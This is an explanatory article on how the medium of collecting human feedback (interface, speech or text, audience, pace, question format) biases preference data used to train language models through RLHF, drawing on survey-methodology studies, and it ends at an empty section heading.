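# How the medium of feedback collection shapes human preference data for training models

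## From a rater's judgment to a trained model

Preference data record which of two or more language model responses a person judged better, or the scores the person gave them. Developers use these data to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They rely on human judgment because many qualities of a good response, such as a clear explanation or a kind tone, can't be checked against an answer key, and because most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. The people who judge, called raters, always work through some medium. They read the responses on a screen or hear them spoken, then click, type or speak a verdict, with or without a time limit. Survey researchers have studied for decades how such circumstances change people's answers, but research on how they change preference data is recent and limited.

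### One comparison, from screen to model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, follow one example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgments of language models. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma". Another, GPT-4, names Cyril Ramaphosa as president at the time of its last update, then adds that political offices change hands and that the user should check a recent source. Zuma left office in 2018, so the second answer is better informed, but it is also much longer and it hedges. Suppose a rater picks it.

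The interface raters use differs between developers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows several designs. In an early interface from Anthropic, the rater held a conversation with the model and then marked a preference between two replies on an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so ties were impossible. Arena, a public site for comparing models, offers a tie button. The research institute Ai2 puts thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside a single reply. Developers usually discard most of this detail before training by reducing a graded preference to one bit that records which response won.

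A rater may also rank more than two responses at once. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT and showed them between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so ranking nine responses yields 36 comparisons. These comparisons are far from independent, because a rater's tiredness or a screen that makes some responses awkward to read can affect all of them.

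From the comparisons the developer trains a reward model. This is usually a copy of a language model with its last layer swapped for one that returns a single number, a score for a given response to a given prompt. Nobody tells the network what any score should be. The developer infers the scores from the raters' choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that dates from 1952:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

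Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two responses, and p is the probability that a rater prefers the first. The formula gives a probability because raters disagree; those who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer a score of 3 and the Zuma answer a score of 1, the difference is 2 and p is 1/(1 + 0.135), or 0.88, so about 88 raters in 100 should choose Ramaphosa. If the scores were equal, p would be 0.5. Adding ten points to both scores would not change p, because the formula uses only the difference between them.

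Training works in the opposite direction, fitting the scores to raters' choices. For each comparison, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.13 if the rater chose Ramaphosa and 2.13 if the rater chose Zuma. Training adjusts the network in small steps to reduce the average penalty over the whole dataset. If 88 of every 100 raters choose Ramaphosa, the average penalty for this pair is smallest when the two scores are about 2 apart.

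The reward model then takes the raters' place. In the last stage of the InstructGPT work, the language model wrote responses to prompts from a set of about 31,000 that had no human labels. The reward model scored the responses, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from its starting point. Some newer methods, the best known of which is direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the same kind of comparisons. With either approach, if raters tended to pick answers that ended with a polite caveat, the finished model may add caveats even when answering questions that no rater saw.

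### What the formula leaves out

The Bradley-Terry formula models a rater's choice using only two scores, one for each response. It has no term for whether the rater read or heard the responses, what kind of button they used, who was asking, or how much time they had. Anyone who fits it to preference data therefore assumes that the label depends only on the two responses. If the medium also influenced the choice, the fitted scores will include that influence.

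Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, describe the same assumption in practical terms, saying that developers suppose the interface does not matter or is already designed well enough to elicit stable preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that the judgments are better understood as survey measurements. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists what a reward model combines into a single number, including helpfulness, tone, length, the rater's psychology and culture, and "the interface they used".

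Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), who are among the sharper critics of the assumption that ratings reflect settled preferences, grant in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that it probably holds well enough where one response is clearly better. A rater who knows who governs South Africa will presumably reject "Jacob Zuma" whether answering on paper, by telephone or in a hurry. The assumption is more doubtful for closer calls, such as which of two replies to a grieving user is kinder, or which of two accounts of a political quarrel is fairer. Raters may have no settled view on such a pair and form one only while answering, based on whatever happens to stand out.

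Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position: Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, note that a rating task looks much like a web survey, with a prompt followed by a fixed set of answers. They borrow a standard account from survey research, in which a person answers in four steps: understanding the question, recalling what is relevant, combining it into a judgment, and fitting that judgment to one of the options. The medium can interfere at any of these steps. A rater who hears the responses read aloud may mishear or forget one, and a rater answering in front of others may reach one judgment and report another.

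Eckman and her co-authors also describe the limits of this likeness. Surveys mostly ask people about themselves and end when the questions run out, whereas raters mostly judge something outside themselves and make the same kind of judgment repeatedly, often until they decide to stop. A finding about how people report their drinking may not carry over to how they compare two summaries of a news article. Evidence from surveys, from labelling tasks in general (such as marking hateful posts) and from preference judgments of model outputs therefore deserves different weight. The last kind is the most directly relevant, but also the scarcest.

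### Four choices that travel together

"Medium" loosely covers at least four separate choices. The presentation medium is how the responses reach the rater, mainly as text or speech. The response medium is how the rater gives the judgment, whether by clicking, moving a slider, typing or speaking. The third choice is who or what the rater seems to be answering, which may be a bare form, a chatbot with a name and a voice, or a person. The fourth is pace, meaning how much time the rater has and who controls it.

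Pierzchala, in *Disparate Modes and Their Effect on Instrument Design*, a paper on building questionnaires that work in several media, divides the common survey methods along almost the same lines:

| | Telephone interview | Face-to-face interview | Web form | Paper form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions reach the respondent as | speech | speech | text | text |
| The respondent answers by | speaking | speaking | typing | writing |
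| Who runs the session | interviewer | interviewer | respondent | respondent |
| Who sets the pace | respondent and interviewer | respondent and interviewer | respondent and computer | respondent |

The telephone and the web form differ in all four rows. The rows are a simplification, though, because they show no difference between the two kinds of interview, and anyone who has taken part in both knows that they are not the same. Understanding Society's *Mode Effects* (2019), a briefing from a large British household survey, lists six dimensions, including privacy and the amount of technology involved. For preference data, privacy fits most naturally with the question of whom the rater seems to be answering.

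Suppose a developer puts the South African question to 1,000 raters by telephone and to another 1,000 through a web form, and 85% of the web group choose the Ramaphosa answer against 70% of the telephone group. (The figures are invented.) Any of four differences, or a mixture of them, could produce this 15-point gap. The first is presentation, since the telephone raters had to remember one answer while listening to the other, and a caveat that a reader skims in a second takes several seconds to hear. Second, they had to say their choice aloud, and a spoken "the second one" is easier to garble or misrecord than a click. Third, they were talking to a person, so a rater who was unsure of the facts may have been embarrassed to show it and chosen the short, confident reply. Fourth, an interviewer was waiting on the line, so they couldn't stop to think or look the answer up. Gallup, the polling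 company, describes most of these differences when it compares its own telephone and web surveys. Its telephone respondents must hear and remember the options, and they may be less frank with the interviewer, who also controls the pace.

The two groups may also have been different kinds of people to begin with. Survey researchers call the means of collecting answers the "mode", and a mode effect is a difference in answers caused by the medium through which the same question is asked or answered. Tomova, Silverwood and colleagues (2025), in *How can the use of different modes of survey data collection introduce bias?*, class mode effects as systematic measurement error and distinguish them from mode selection, where different kinds of people take part through different media. Randomly assigning raters to the telephone or the web deals with selection, provided that about the same share of each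 group, and the same sort of person, finishes the task. Random assignment does not separate the four components.

The experiment needs intermediate conditions to separate these effects. *Assessing the Effect of Data Collection Mode on Measurement* (Jäckle, Roberts and Lynn, 2008) describes such an experiment, built for the European Social Survey. One group answered an interviewer face to face with showcards, which are printed cards that list the answer options. A second group answered face to face without the cards, and a third answered the same questionnaire as the second by telephone. Comparing the first two groups isolates the effect of seeing the options. Comparing the second and third gives the combined effect of all the other differences between a visit and a call, including the interviewer's physical presence. Separating the effects matters because they have different remedies. A developer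 whose raters forget the first response can show them a transcript, but that won't help if the raters are embarrassed in front of the interviewer.

### Bias, shortcuts and noise

Explanations of mode effects often cite two mechanisms, social desirability bias and satisficing. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make one look good to whoever may learn of them. Jäckle and her co-authors note that people do this deliberately or without noticing. A rater who likes the blunter of two replies might still choose the courteous one when somebody is listening. Satisficing means giving an acceptable answer with less thought than the question needs. How much people satisfice depends on the difficulty of the task and on their ability and motivation, and a medium can alter both the difficulty and the motivation. In the South African example, a satisficing rater might choose the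 longer answer because it looks more careful, without considering whether either name is right.

A medium can add random noise to preference data or bias it towards certain responses. If the buttons on a telephone screen are so small that raters sometimes hit the wrong one, the errors affect both responses, and with enough comparisons the better-liked response still comes out ahead, though by a smaller margin than it should. A synthetic voice that makes long answers tedious biases raters against the longer answer in pair after pair. Hiring more raters to listen to the same voice would only make the developer more confident in a biased estimate. Satisficing can cause either problem. Raters who stop paying attention and choose at random add noise, while raters who always choose the response they heard last introduce bias, unless the developer shuffles the order.

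Ghafouri and colleagues make a related distinction. A rater who chooses one response over another in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and training on it can be defensible. But if the choice depends on the wording of the question or the order of presentation, a model trained on it learns how the questionnaire influences answers.

Lambert estimates that a small contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000, with weekly deliveries over perhaps six weeks and a good share of the early batches unusable. Survey experience suggests that the medium affects the price. According to Understanding Society, each interview costs much less online than with an interviewer, but running two modes side by side raises the fixed costs. Published practice offers little guidance on whether a more expensive medium is worth the money. Lambert calls the design of rating interfaces more an art than a science,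 and as of 2026 no open model came with both its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them.

The collector must choose a medium, decide how much to spend on it, and check afterwards whether the choice made a difference. Checking is harder here than in a survey about smoking, where a true answer exists even if the researcher doesn't know it. On most attitude questions, Gallup observes, people have not considered how they feel until someone asks, and the answers they give by telephone and online may both be sincere. If the same raters find one condolence message kinder when they read it and the other kinder when they hear it, no outside record shows which judgment is correct, so the collector has to decide which one the model should learn from.

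## Social desirability and who the rater seems to be answering

Social desirability bias enters at the last of the four steps of answering, when a person who has reached a judgment considers who might learn of it. Graduates who failed a university course remember failing, but they may tell an interviewer that it never happened. They have no such reason to lie about which bus they took to campus. The bias therefore depends on both the question and the audience, and a change of medium often changes the audience.

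People may not edit their answers deliberately. Roberts and Jäckle (2012), in *Causes of Mode Effects*, reason that people who consciously edit their answers should take longer to respond. But the telephone interviews in which they found more flattering answers were no longer than the face-to-face ones. The researchers suggest that flattering answers may come to mind more easily. If so, a promise of anonymity may do little to change some respondents' answers, because they don't know they are editing them.

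### Answers checked against records

Most comparisons of media can't show which answers are true. In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) were able to check recent university graduates' answers about their academic histories against the university's records. They randomly assigned the graduates to a human interviewer on the telephone, an automated telephone system or a web form. Web respondents reported embarrassing facts most often and were the most accurate, those who spoke to an interviewer were the least accurate, and those who used the automated system were in between. This suggests that the human interviewer accounts for only part of the difference between telephone interviews and web forms.

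Researchers can rarely check answers against records, so they usually assume that the more embarrassing answer is the more honest one, which can be wrong. Park, Aggarwal and Jeong asked women in rural Liberia and Malawi about violence by their partners, either face to face or through private self-interviewing. Self-interviewing raised reported violence by 13 percentage points in Malawi and 4 in Liberia. But it also changed the answers to harmless placebo questions, and many women seemed to misunderstand the self-interview questions.

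Misunderstanding inflates the figure for anything that most people have not experienced. Suppose 20% of women have experienced violence and 10% of all answers are accidentally reversed. The survey will record 26%, made up of 18% who report violence correctly and 8% who report it by mistake. Similarly, if a fifth of raters prefer the ruder of two model responses, a private but confusing interface will make that response look more popular even if the raters are no more candid.

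### Opinions by telephone and on the web

Pew Research Center's *From Telephone to the Web* (2015) reports a similar comparison for opinions, which no record can verify. Pew randomly assigned 3,003 members of its national panel, all of whom normally answered online, to a telephone interviewer or a web form and asked both groups the same 60 questions. The groups differed by 5.5 percentage points on average, and the gaps ranged from 0 to 18 points. The average somewhat overstates the effect because, for each question, Pew compared either a commonly reported answer or the answer with the largest gap, whichever gave the bigger difference. Most of the gaps below five points could also have arisen by chance.

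| Answer | Telephone | Web |
|---|---|---|
| "Very satisfied" with family life | 62% | 44% |
| "Very satisfied" with social life | 43% | 29% |
| Gays and lesbians face "a lot" of discrimination | 62% | 48% |
| Black people face "a lot" of discrimination (white respondents) | 50% | 37% |
| Black people face "a lot" of discrimination (black respondents) | 71% | 86% |
| "Very unfavorable" view of Hillary Clinton | 19% | 27% |
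| The same, among Republicans and those who lean Republican | 36% | 53% |
| Anti-terrorism policies restrict civil liberties too much | 50% | 51% |

The largest gaps concerned people's private lives, discrimination, and strong dislike of politicians. People on the telephone mostly avoided the harshest option without changing sides. Clinton's favourable ratings, for example, were 57% by telephone and 53% on the web. When Pew asked people to rate Democratic leaders in Congress from 0 to 100, 45% of telephone respondents chose a number between 34 and 66, against 36% on the web. If raters soften their verdicts on model responses in the same way, the damage may be small where training uses only the winner of each pair, except in close pairs, where a little softening can change which response wins.

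White respondents reported more discrimination against black people to a telephone interviewer than to a web form, and black respondents reported less. A plausible explanation is that both groups shifted their answers towards what they thought a stranger would be comfortable hearing. Because the shifts went in opposite directions, a developer couldn't remove the effect by subtracting a fixed number of points from every telephone answer.

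The topic of a question also does not reliably predict whether answers will differ. Pew found no significant difference in reported happiness or volunteering, though people might be expected to exaggerate both to an interviewer. It also found none on discrimination against women, on most questions about religion, or on what people had done the day before, such as exercising or reading a newspaper. Yet telephone respondents were six percentage points more likely to say they were very satisfied with local traffic, which is not an embarrassing subject. Some of what looks like social desirability bias may be a general tendency to sound cheerful in conversation.

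### Separating speech from human presence

Pew's telephone respondents had to both speak and deal with a person. Schober, Conrad and colleagues (2015), in *Precision and Disclosure in Text and Voice Interviews on Smartphones*, separated these two conditions. They randomly assigned 634 iPhone users to four groups, which answered by voice or by text message, to either a human or an automated interviewer. The same ten professional interviewers handled both the human calls and the human text messages. The automated calls used recordings of a woman reading the questions and speech recognition software. Each group answered the same 32 questions, taken from American social surveys and earlier research on survey methods.

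Fifteen of the questions had answers that were more or less embarrassing. People gave the most embarrassing answers more often by text than by voice, and more often to an automated interviewer than to a human. The two effects were independent, so automation made about as much difference in text as in speech. Of those who answered by text, 46.4% said they had been smokers at some time and 25.4% said they exercised less than once a week, compared with 36.6% and 12.9% by voice. Automation mattered more for other questions, including how often people drank and attended religious services.

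Schober and colleagues also looked for signs of careful answering. Texters gave fewer round numbers than people interviewed by voice when asked, for instance, how many films they had seen in the past year. The gap ranged from 12 to more than 30 percentage points on four of the eight numerical questions. Texters were also less likely to give the same answer to nearly all of seven policy questions. Their odds of doing so were about half those of voice respondents, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.27 to 0.99, so the true difference may be slight. Whether the interviewer was human made no difference to either measure.

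Rounding therefore probably has more to do with pace than with embarrassment. Messages in text interviews were typically about 16 seconds apart, compared with 4 seconds between turns in speech, and the texters who took longest rounded least. A developer who replaces a human interviewer with a recorded voice may get franker judgments but not more careful ones.

The participants were volunteers interviewed in 2012, and more of them abandoned the automated interviews (14%) than the human ones (5%). Schober and colleagues calculate that this dropout can't explain the difference in frankness, because the people who quit would have had to disclose 98% less than those who finished to account for it. The texters also had unusual privacy, because they answered with a single character that would mean nothing to someone sitting nearby, whereas people on a call had to say the answer aloud.

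Roberts and Jäckle analysed 1,718 interviews from the Budapest area in the European Social Survey experiment described earlier, counting how often people gave the more respectable answer to 23 questions on subjects such as immigration, voting and religious attendance. Telephone respondents did so on 3.5 percentage points more of the questions than people who heard the same questionnaire face to face. If a human presence makes people guarded, an interviewer in the room should have had the stronger effect. Showing people the answer options on a card made no detectable difference.

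Roberts and Jäckle suggest that an interviewer who visits in person can more easily earn trust and convince people that the survey is legitimate and confidential. But their result has other possible explanations. The telephone sample contained fewer manual workers (25% against 36%) and fewer people who had not finished high school (17% against 27%), and both groups tended to give fewer respectable answers in the first place. Roberts and Jäckle adjusted for these differences but could not adjust for unmeasured ones. They also decided for themselves which answers counted as respectable, and did not check whether interviewers used the cards as intended.

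In *A Randomized Experiment Evaluating Survey Mode Effects for Video Interviewing*, Endres, Hillygus and colleagues avoided the problem of differing samples by assigning people to a medium only after they had agreed to take part. The 157 participants first completed a survey online, then answered many of the same questions to an interviewer, either in person or by video. Answers did not differ significantly between the two kinds of interview. Both produced slightly more socially desirable answers than the online survey, but repetition may have contributed because the online survey always came first.

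These experiments give good reason to expect that people will be more guarded when speaking to a human interviewer than when filling in a form, but they are much weaker evidence about which kinds of human contact make people most guarded. People may trust a stranger on the telephone less than one at the door, and their frankness probably depends on what they expect the listener to do with the answer.

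### When the interviewer is an AI

AI voice interviewers combine automation, which made Schober's respondents franker, with speech, which made them less frank. Unlike the 2012 recordings, they can also hold a conversation. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a review written partly by employees of a company that builds such systems, cites a finding that more conversational chatbots led people to disclose more about themselves but also slightly increased social desirability bias. Both can increase together because a friendly listener may encourage people to open up and also give them someone to impress.

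Most of the early field studies tested whether the technology worked. Lang and Eskenazi (2025) showed that an AI telephone interviewer could administer a survey to 2,739 people in Peru. Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Telephone Surveying*, called 104 members of an American panel, 30 of whom completed the main survey. Most of those who gave feedback felt at least as comfortable with the AI as with a human interviewer. But people who feel comfortable may still not answer candidly, and the study had no comparison group that answered the same questions from a human interviewer. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, randomly assigned 571 people in Germany to discuss migration with an AI by voice, by text or by whichever of the two they preferred. That study also had no human interviewers, and Wuttke and colleagues caution that their voice and text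 systems differed in more than the medium.

Smaller studies give some clues about how people treat an AI listener. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), some participants felt less social pressure without a human listener, but some put less effort into explaining themselves. *Disclose with Care* (2026), an experiment with 188 people, confirmed that people tend to reveal more than they need to when a chatbot interviews them on a sensitive topic. Participants left less identifying information in the transcript when they were offered AI help with editing it afterwards. A developer who asks raters to explain their choices to a chatbot may therefore collect personal details unrelated to the responses being rated.

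One recent result contradicts the usual finding that people answer more frankly in text. Grau, Zierau and Blohm (2026), in *The Impact Of Voice Interfaces On Strategic Misreporting During Self-Disclosure*, asked 155 people about their health habits through a voice or text interface. Those who spoke claimed fewer good habits, while reports of bad habits did not differ significantly. Typing may give people time to compose a flattering answer. The study was small and had no health records to check the answers against, so it does not outweigh Schober's larger experiment, but it is a reason to test a new interface rather than assume that text is always franker.

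Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, cite research in which people were more likely to cheat on a coin-tossing task when they reported the result to a machine than to a human. A rater who feels unobserved may admit to an unpopular opinion, but may also claim to have read a long response they only skimmed.

AI interviewers could also give raters a more uniform audience. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) found that job interviews conducted by AI were more structured and consistent than those conducted by people. For preference data, this consistency has a drawback as well as a benefit, because the influences of 50 human interviewers may largely average out, whereas those of a single synthetic voice would not.

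None of these studies randomly assigned people to an AI or a human interviewer and compared their answers to sensitive questions. They therefore leave open whether an AI voice can keep people as engaged as a conversation does while they answer as candidly as they would on a web form.

### The audiences that raters have

Most raters read responses on a screen and click a button, which most resembles the automated text condition in Schober's experiment, where people were frankest. Raters probably also have less reason to shade their answers, because comparing two summaries means judging somebody else's work, not revealing something about themselves as they would when answering a question about drinking. Social desirability bias is therefore likely to be small for most pairs of responses.

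Some judgments reveal something about the rater. A rater may find a detailed answer about recreational drugs more useful than a refusal but choose the refusal to avoid seeming reckless. A rater who laughs at a joke about an ethnic group may still mark it as worse. Political comparisons carry a similar risk. Pew Research Center describes a December 2015 experiment in which Donald Trump did about six points better among Republicans online than with a live interviewer, though Pew was unsure how large such an effect is in general, or whether it exists at all. Raters may also hesitate to admit that they did not understand a technical answer, and choose it because it sounds expert.

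The design of the form can make it easier for people to admit they don't know. In Pew's experiment, the web form had a button for people who had never heard of a politician or were unsure, while telephone interviewers accepted such an answer but didn't offer it. On the web, 40% gave no rating of Harry Reid, then the Senate majority leader, compared with 31% by telephone. The option made no difference for famous figures such as Clinton. A button labelled "I can't judge this" might similarly help separate real preferences from guesses on difficult pairs.

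Even without an interviewer, raters may answer with their employer in mind. Ouyang and colleagues chose the contractors for InstructGPT partly by how closely they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which responses were better. Checking a rater's labels against a guideline or other raters' answers also creates pressure to agree. If continued work depends on agreement, a sensible rater will try to predict the checker's opinion. The developer may want this when the guideline defines the task, such as deciding whether a response contains medical advice. But if the developer wants to know which of two condolence messages people find kinder, the dataset will underestimate how much people disagree.

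In a live chat, users may feel that they are answering the model itself. Pressing thumbs-down on a reply from an assistant with a name and a warm voice can feel like criticising someone to their face. The closest evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2026), in which a chatbot sorted people's open-ended answers into categories during a survey and asked them to confirm the result. People sometimes agreed with categories that did not fit. They may have been polite or found it easier to say yes, but either tendency would inflate ratings when a model asks whether its answer was helpful.

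A developer building a system that will talk to millions of strangers might reasonably prefer raters' public judgments to their private ones. Asked about an offensive joke, for example, a rater may report in private what they enjoy and in public what they would defend. The danger is that the developer mistakes one kind of judgment for the other, or mixes the two because some raters worked by voice and others by clicking.

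### Choosing differently for an AI in training

Raters usually know that their choices will train a model, and knowing this may affect what they choose. Treiman, Ho and Kool tested the idea with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

In the first experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half supposedly from an AI and half from another person. The experimenters told 110 participants that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and told the other 103 nothing about training. Participants who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers, those of $3 or less (p = 0.01), but the two groups did not differ in their responses to fairer offers. The reported test statistic implies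 a gap of roughly a third of a standard deviation for the unfair offers.

These participants might have been protecting their own future earnings. To test this, a second experiment, with about 335 people, added a group who expected the AI to face other people, not themselves. This group also rejected more unfair offers than the control group, and Treiman and colleagues found no statistical difference between it and the group training an AI for themselves. Both training groups differed from the control group by 0.6 to 0.7 of a standard deviation, more than in the first experiment. But the bonus was only 5% of the payout from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost at most 15 cents.

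Treiman and colleagues attribute the result to a desire to make AI fair. Their design allows another explanation, because participants in the training groups, but not the control group, saw a picture of a webcam on every round as a reminder that an AI was learning from them. The picture may make people feel watched, and people who feel watched may act more fairly whether or not anything is being trained. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by showing the webcam to everyone, or by mentioning the training without any picture.

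The same group found the same basic effect in further experiments. *The consequences of AI training on human decision making* (2024) reports five studies, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People who had trained an AI continued to reject more unfair offers when they returned for a session they knew would not be used for training. For preference data, this suggests that someone who has spent weeks as a rater may no longer choose as an ordinary user would. This evidence is indirect, since splitting $10 is very different from comparing two paragraphs.

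### Testing for an audience effect in preference ratings

The experiments described so far involved surveys, interviews and bargaining games, and none had people choose between model responses in front of different audiences. A direct test would keep the responses, screen and buttons the same for every rater and change only who raters believe will see their choices.

The experimenter could first ask a separate group which response in each pair would look better to choose, rather than rely on the researchers' own sense of what is respectable. About half the pairs should concern sensitive matters, such as drugs, politics or jokes about a group, and half harmless ones, such as two recipes for lentil soup. Once raters agree to take part, the experimenter would randomly assign them to one of four conditions. The first group would learn that nobody can connect their choices to their names. For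 the second, a named reviewer would check each choice. The third would choose while a person watched by video, and the fourth while an AI voice acknowledged each answer. Pay should be the same in every condition and not depend on agreement with anyone.

The main result would be how much more often observed raters choose the respectable response than anonymous raters do. If the gap is eight points on sensitive pairs and one point on recipes, the audience probably accounts for about seven of the eight points. A similar gap on both kinds of pair would suggest that being watched mainly affects how carefully people read. The harmless pairs serve the same purpose as the placebo questions in Liberia and Malawi. Repeating a few pairs later in the session would show whether anonymous raters consistently choose the less respectable response or just make more mistakes.

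Such an experiment would need around 1,300 raters in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 5.5 points, the average in Pew's study, on a single pair that divides raters about evenly. It would need fewer if each rater judged many pairs, though how many fewer depends on how strongly each rater's choices correlate with one another. A developer who already employs several hundred raters could run a smaller version by varying only the notice at the top of the screen. Half the raters would read that a reviewer will see their choices and half that their choices are anonymous, provided that both notices are true.

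## Rater effort and the form of the question

Even a rater with nobody to impress may judge badly, because comparing two long responses is tiring. In 1991 the social psychologist Jon Krosnick applied "satisficing", a word coined by the economist Herbert Simon, to survey respondents who put too little effort into the four steps of answering. Some respondents go through every step carelessly and settle for the first answer that seems good enough. Others skip recalling and weighing information and pick whatever answer looks defensible.

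In Krosnick's account, satisficing depends on the difficulty of the task and the rater's ability and motivation, all of which vary in preference rating. Two long answers about tax law are harder to compare than two jokes, and a rater who has never programmed can't easily judge code. Motivation may fade by the hundredth pair of the day, especially if the developer pays by the pair, since raters then earn more per hour by reading less. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a dissertation on how people label training data, cites an analysis of an online forum for crowdworkers that found pay was by far their most important motive. But some would accept slightly lower pay for enjoyable work, and in another study people did more labelling when they believed it would help medical research.

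### Traces of low effort

Survey researchers can't observe how hard people think, so they look for patterns that shortcuts tend to leave. One is straightlining, where a respondent ticks the same option all the way down a grid of questions. A rater scoring a response for accuracy, tone and helpfulness might similarly give it a 5 on everything. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports a milder version of this among crowdworkers who checked model responses for ten kinds of error. Some responses belonged to a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also marked them as factually wrong more often, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Hosking and his co-authors suspect that a bad first impression influenced the other answers, which can happen even to raters who are trying hard.

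Satisficing can also make answers depend on the order of the options. A respondent reading a list may take the first reasonable option and ignore the rest, and a rater may likewise choose the first response if it seems adequate. People who hear the options may favour the last one instead. Respondents can also avoid a decision by saying "don't know" or "no difference", and raters can do the same by calling a pair a tie, which is easy to defend. Ties and "don't know" answers can be honest, though, and Eckman and colleagues describe a long dispute over whether surveys should offer such options. In one labelling experiment they cite, half the raters had a "don't know" option. Fewer than 3% used it, and it did not change the overall distribution of labels.

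Choosing the longer of two responses is a shortcut specific to comparisons, because raters can see which one is longer without reading either. In Hosking's data, scores rose with length until the responses became repetitive. But a longer response may be better, so length bias alone does not prove that raters made little effort.

People also avoid answers that create more work. Eckman and colleagues note that survey respondents learn to say "no" when a "yes" brings follow-up questions. In one of Beck's experiments, raters reviewed suggested labels they believed came from an AI, and they corrected fewer errors when they also had to supply the right value. A preference interface that requires a written reason only for strong preferences will probably collect fewer strong preferences.

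These shortcuts affect training data differently. Suppose raters judge 70 of every 100 pairs carefully and pick the longer response in the other 30. If length is unrelated to quality, the longer response wins about 35 of the careful judgments and all 30 of the careless ones, or 65 in total. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that win rate corresponds to a score about 0.6 points higher for the longer response. If the raters had instead marked those 30 pairs as ties, a developer who discards ties would have less data but would not train the model to write longer answers.

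### Position in a batch and layout of the screen

In a study published in 2024 and summarised in Beck's dissertation, Beck, Eckman and others tested whether raters label tweets for hate speech and offensive language differently as they work through a batch. Raters became less likely to apply either label as the task went on. The decline was statistically significant but small.

The experiment could not show why this happened, and the possible explanations call for different remedies. Tired raters may have stopped looking closely and left more tweets unmarked, in which case shorter batches would help. Raters who had just read dozens of hateful tweets may have found the next one mild by comparison, and a break might not help if the tweets after it were just as hateful. Or practice may have made raters more accurate, in which case the later labels were better.

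In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found that labels and ratings in three crowdsourced datasets depended partly on the items just before them. After a poor item, a rater might score the next one higher or lower than it deserved. Comparisons should offer some protection that separate scores lack, because a rater left in a harsh mood by one pair will probably be harsh on both responses in the next.

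The layout of the questions also affects raters' answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an earlier study by Beck and others in which raters labelled tweets. When the questions about hate speech and offensive language were on one screen, raters marked 41.3% of tweets as hate speech. When the questions were on separate screens, they marked 46.6% if the hate speech question came first and 39.3% if it came second. A developer who asks raters whether a response is harmful and whether it is rude might see similar shifts, but the raters in this study were labelling tweets, not comparing model responses.

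### Scoring responses or choosing between them

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested how the form of the question affects preference judgments. They used 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen crowdworkers scored responses one at a time from 1 to 7. Another thirteen saw the responses in pairs and picked the better one or called them equal. Four people judged each item, and the researchers combined the answers of three of them. They then converted the scores into choices by counting the higher-scoring response as the winner.

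The two formats gave different results on 59.4% of the pairs. On about 45% of pairs, one format produced a winner and the other a tie, while they produced opposite winners on only 14.2%. Scoring produced ties on 40.8% of pairs, compared with 30.9% for the other format, perhaps because raters mostly used the upper part of the scale. About 80% of responses scored above 4.

Because different people used each format, the 59.4% also includes ordinary disagreement between raters. Bansal and colleagues measured this by comparing one rater's choices with the majority of three others who used the same format. They gave half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same rule, agreement between the two formats is about 63%. Changing the format therefore produced roughly as much disagreement as changing the rater. The combined judgments of three people should be steadier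 than one person's, so the format probably had some effect of its own, but the 59.4% greatly overstates it.

A cleaner experiment would have the same raters judge the same pairs in both formats, some weeks apart, and repeat some pairs in the same format. The repeats matter because raters are not fully consistent even in the same format. *Consistency is Key* (2023) examined four language tasks and found that, in all of them, people changed some of their answers when they labelled the same items again.

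Bansal and colleagues also tried a mixed format, in which raters saw both responses together but scored each from 1 to 7. In 58% of 500 comparisons, the winner differed from the one based on scoring each response alone. The researchers suggest that people notice different qualities when responses appear side by side. In one example, raters who compared the two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while raters who scored them separately marked the dense one down for not following the instructions. This explanation is plausible, since a rater who sees only one response is more likely to compare it with the request, but the mixed format does not rule out inconsistency between raters either.

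The format also affected which trained system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, collecting both from GPT-3.5 Turbo because human judgments were too expensive. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new prompts, and human raters compared the picks with responses from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. When raters chose between responses, the choice-trained system won 45.1% of the time, the score-trained system 39.2%, and a randomly selected Alpaca response 33.9%. The choice-trained system's lead disappeared when raters scored responses separately, with the two systems improving on the random response by 4.3 and 5 points respectively. A developer who trains and evaluates with the same question format may therefore overestimate how much users will notice the improvement.

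### Asking about errors first

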